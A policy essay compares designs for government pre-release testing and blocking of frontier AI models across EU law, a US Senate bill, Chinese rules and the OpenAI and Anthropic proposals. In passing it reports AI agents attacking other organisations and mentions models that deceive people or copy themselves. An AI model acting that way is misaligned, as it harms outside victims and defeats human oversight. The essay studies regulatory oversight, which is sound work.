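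There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but doesn't connect this testing to Article 92.

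The AI Office is still working out how to use the access it can demand. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on placing independent evaluators inside developers, and asks how long the evaluators should stay, what they should see and when a developer may redact their findings. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. A tip from an employee could help a unit of 36 people decide which models to examine.

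### A compulsory test that no model can fail

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a US Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of covered models to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused would face the bill's harshest penalties, a ban on releasing the model and a fine of at least $1 million a day.

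But the bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had cooperated could then release the model regardless of the findings. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

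The bill sets no time limit for a test and doesn't specify whether a developer that has handed over its materials must wait for the result. The most natural reading is that a developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department requests. But if a court decided that taking part meant completing the test, the department could delay a release indefinitely by working slowly. The bill also has no rules for protecting the model weights the department collects, although a store of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

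Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. It calls the bill de facto regulation, because it creates a duty to provide information and a penalty for refusing, and predicts that it will turn into active regulation. That seems to be part of the bill's purpose, since it asks the department to recommend licensing requirements and other forms of oversight. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to Legisletter. One title of a larger draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office has the same section headings, so the programme could also reach a vote as part of that bill.

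### China stops services for what they say

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company can offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company assesses the service and files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also putting questions to the models themselves. The government can block a launch if the company doesn't get through this process.

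The assessment mainly covers content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When the model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

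These tests check the safeguards on the finished service. A model that could design a pathogen would pass if it refused to discuss pathogens, and nobody would learn what it could do with the refusals removed. The 2024 standard advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no test for those abilities. The rule also applies to services offered to the public in China, so it doesn't clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights. China's example shows that a government can run compulsory checks before release on a large scale, but not that such checks find dangerous capabilities.

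### What OpenAI and Anthropic would let the government do

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI says CAISI's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. It would also have to delay release until the evaluation was finished or a deadline set by law had passed.

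In a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan calls this arrangement a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. Khan thinks it is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither publication nor a later lawsuit can undo one. Disclosure would still have some force, because a company that published a government warning and launched anyway would struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

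Anthropic's chief executive goes further. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". The detailed framework that Anthropic published with his essay is more tentative and offers legislators a menu of options. Anthropic would let an agency act on four violations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
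- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework does not expressly require approval before each release. The reports that the agency reviews include system cards, which developers publish when they deploy a model, and risk reports, which they publish every six months. The agency might therefore see the decisive evidence only after launch, when being able to reverse a release would matter more than being able to block it.

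| Design | What officials can demand | What can follow from a bad result | What happens without a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Anything up to weights and employee-level access, for an investigation | Conditions, restriction or recall | The model can launch, since tests aren't routine |
| S. 2938, proposed | Code, training data and weights | Advice to the developer and reports to Congress | Unclear, because the bill sets no deadline |
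| China's rules, in force | The company's assessment of its service | Refusal | The service can't launch |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A CAISI evaluation before release | Advice and required disclosure | The model may launch after the deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | Reports, with outside evaluators testing the models | Fines, a bar on further models or limits on current ones | The agency can treat the missing evaluation as a violation |

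### When the tester misses its deadline

If CAISI didn't finish in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", OpenAI would let the developer release the model without penalty. If the agency can complete 10 evaluations a year and 16 models are due, six would ship untested under OpenAI's rule, whereas those six would have to wait if no model could launch without a test.

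The second rule causes longer delays each year if the shortage continues. The six waiting models join 16 new ones the next year, the agency tests 10 of the 22, and 12 are left. After *n* years, 6*n* models are waiting. A model that joins the queue at the end of the third year has 18 ahead of it and waits 1.8 years, by which time it is probably obsolete. OpenAI's rule creates no backlog, but more than a third of the models go untested every year.

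Releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one harm different people. If a dangerous model is released untested, much of the harm falls on strangers who never bought it. If a safe model is delayed, the developer loses sales and its customers go without a useful product, which might have helped a hospital or found flaws in a bank's software. The developer can calculate its losses and complain to Congress, while the future victims of an attack don't know who they are. Officials, however, have a reason to favor delay, because the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for holding back a safe model.

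Waiting for a test result is worthwhile when *pH* > *W*, where *p* is the chance that the test would prevent a disaster, *H* is the harm from that disaster and *W* is the cost of the delay to everyone. If *p* is 2% and the delay costs $100 million, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $5 billion. A pandemic would easily cause that much harm, but many cyberattacks would not. *p* also depends on what the agency can do with the result. If the developer can ignore the agency's advice, *p* is lower, and so is the value of waiting.

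Khan objects that OpenAI's rule is weakest when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. This would help if several developers submitted models in the same month. It wouldn't fix a permanent shortage, because an agency that can do 10 evaluations a year still couldn't do 16. Khan also suggests matching funding to the workload, which would address the shortage directly. Khan reads the draft Great American AI Act as implying about $100 million a year, which would be just over $6 million for each of 16 models if CAISI spent it all on evaluations. Charging developers for each evaluation would let the budget grow with the number of models submitted.

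The law should also say when the testing period starts. OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" could cover delays the developer caused by, for example, sending a broken version of the model or answering questions slowly. Counting only from the day the tester has full access would remove the temptation to cause such delays. OpenAI also recommends that federal agencies not use frontier systems that have missed a recognised evaluation, which would give developers some reason to cooperate.

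American drug law uses both defaults. A company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of people and the FDA can stop it. AI law could make a similar distinction. After the deadline, a developer could release a model to a limited group if the model stayed on the developer's computers, where it could still be switched off. The developer would have to wait for the test before publishing the weights.

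Deadlines can also reduce the quality of reviews that finish on time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the number of missed deadlines would understate the damage, because rushed evaluations still count as completed.

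### What drug approval gets right

Proposals to license AI models often cite the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, examines the comparison and uses the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires a minimum of experiments and bases permission to sell at least partly on the results. The great advantage of such a system is that missing evidence counts against the company. A drug maker that avoids looking for side effects doesn't get its drug approved, whereas an AI developer under a negligence rule may gain from not looking.

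Carpenter and Ezell find that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in several ways. It is hard to say where an AI product begins and ends once customers fine-tune it and connect it to tools, whereas a drug is a defined substance for a defined use. Regulators can't put sensible probabilities on many of the harms. Some harms could spread far beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for the finished system. Carpenter and Ezell still suggest that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

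The lack of an agreed endpoint may be the greatest practical obstacle. Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on what it will measure, such as deaths within five years. The nearest AI equivalent is the trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, where about 6% completed the central tasks. Suppose a regulator wanted an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubled that rate to 12%, at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

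(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

The trial would therefore need about 706 people, more than four times as many as the original, and around 100,000 hours of paid participation if each person attended as often as the original participants did. It would cover only one kind of danger from one generation of models. A regulator could reserve such trials for models where cheaper tests had already suggested a danger, but it couldn't demand one for every release.

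### What aircraft certification gets wrong

Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before it can carry passengers, and it can ground aircraft already in service. It delegates much of the certification work to the manufacturer's own employees, because they know the design and the agency doesn't have enough engineers.

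Delegation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, the company roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, each time it activated, and important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after many other countries had done so.

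An AI agency that relied on developers' tests could fail in the same way. A company could show it an early version of a model, then add tools or training that made the model more dangerous. Commercial flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating, so the 737 MAX doesn't rule out all delegation. But it suggests that the agency should keep the newest and most dangerous questions for its own staff and require developers to report changes made after the test. Congress similarly limited the FAA's delegation for critical design features in 2020.

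Grounding aircraft is a useful precedent for recalling AI models, but it wouldn't work for models whose weights have been published. Aviation regulators also learn from millions of flights and many minor faults, while an AI agency would have to judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Objections to a power to block

One worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework would exempt companies with AI revenue below $500 million a year unless they spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would protect most start-ups, but a growing company would face the full cost of complying, and perhaps a wait for testing, just as it began to compete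 with the leaders.

Khan points to a less visible form of capture, in which developers use their data and expertise to shape the tests, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's idea of danger. Khan would let companies contribute but have the agency publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say. This is a good answer, though the agency would need staff who could tell when a company's suggestion was self-serving.

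Political abuse is harder to guard against, because a president could use the power to reward friends and punish critics. Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to ask a court for any remedy, act only on the listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect at once but would lapse if a court didn't uphold it. These limits would have made the June 2026 withdrawals much harder to impose without a public explanation.

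If the agency can't rely on its own assessment of risk, it must wait for the developer or an outside evaluator to report the danger. Suppose government scientists with classified knowledge found that a model could supply the missing step in making a weapon, but a competent evaluator without clearance had missed this. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's proposal, the agency couldn't act on its own finding. A better rule would let it present classified evidence to a judge in private. The list of dangers that justify blocking a model should still be short. S. 2938 counts a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets as an AI incident, and a government that could block models on that ground could block almost any useful one.

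The free speech objection is mainly American. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A researcher who publishes a model's weights would have a stronger claim than a company that sells access to a service. The government would reply that it was restricting what a product can do rather than the ideas it expresses. It could cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market. The Court based that decision on the law's aim of protecting users' data.

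How the Supreme Court would treat model weights is uncertain, but an older case suggests how to design a law that is more likely to survive a challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down a state's system for approving films in advance. It said that a censor must go to court promptly, prove its case there and hold up the film only briefly before a ruling. Anthropic's option of court enforcement resembles this procedure. A rule that kept models in an open-ended queue would be much more vulnerable, and China's test for political content would almost certainly fail in an American court.

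The last objection is that a country that blocks its own models will fall behind countries that don't. Applying the rules to everyone who sells in the market partly addresses this. The AI Act covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, and S. 2938 would cover anyone deploying a large enough model in American commerce. A short delay also does little harm if the country's lead is longer than the delay. AISI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so a 30-day test would use up only part of that lead. However, in the example where six models are left in the queue after one year, a developer would wait about seven months, which could use up the whole lead.

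No national law can stop someone from downloading a dangerous model that a foreign company has published, so blocking a domestic model protects the public only until a foreign equivalent appears. The tester can use that time to warn software maintainers, something it could do without the power to block a release.
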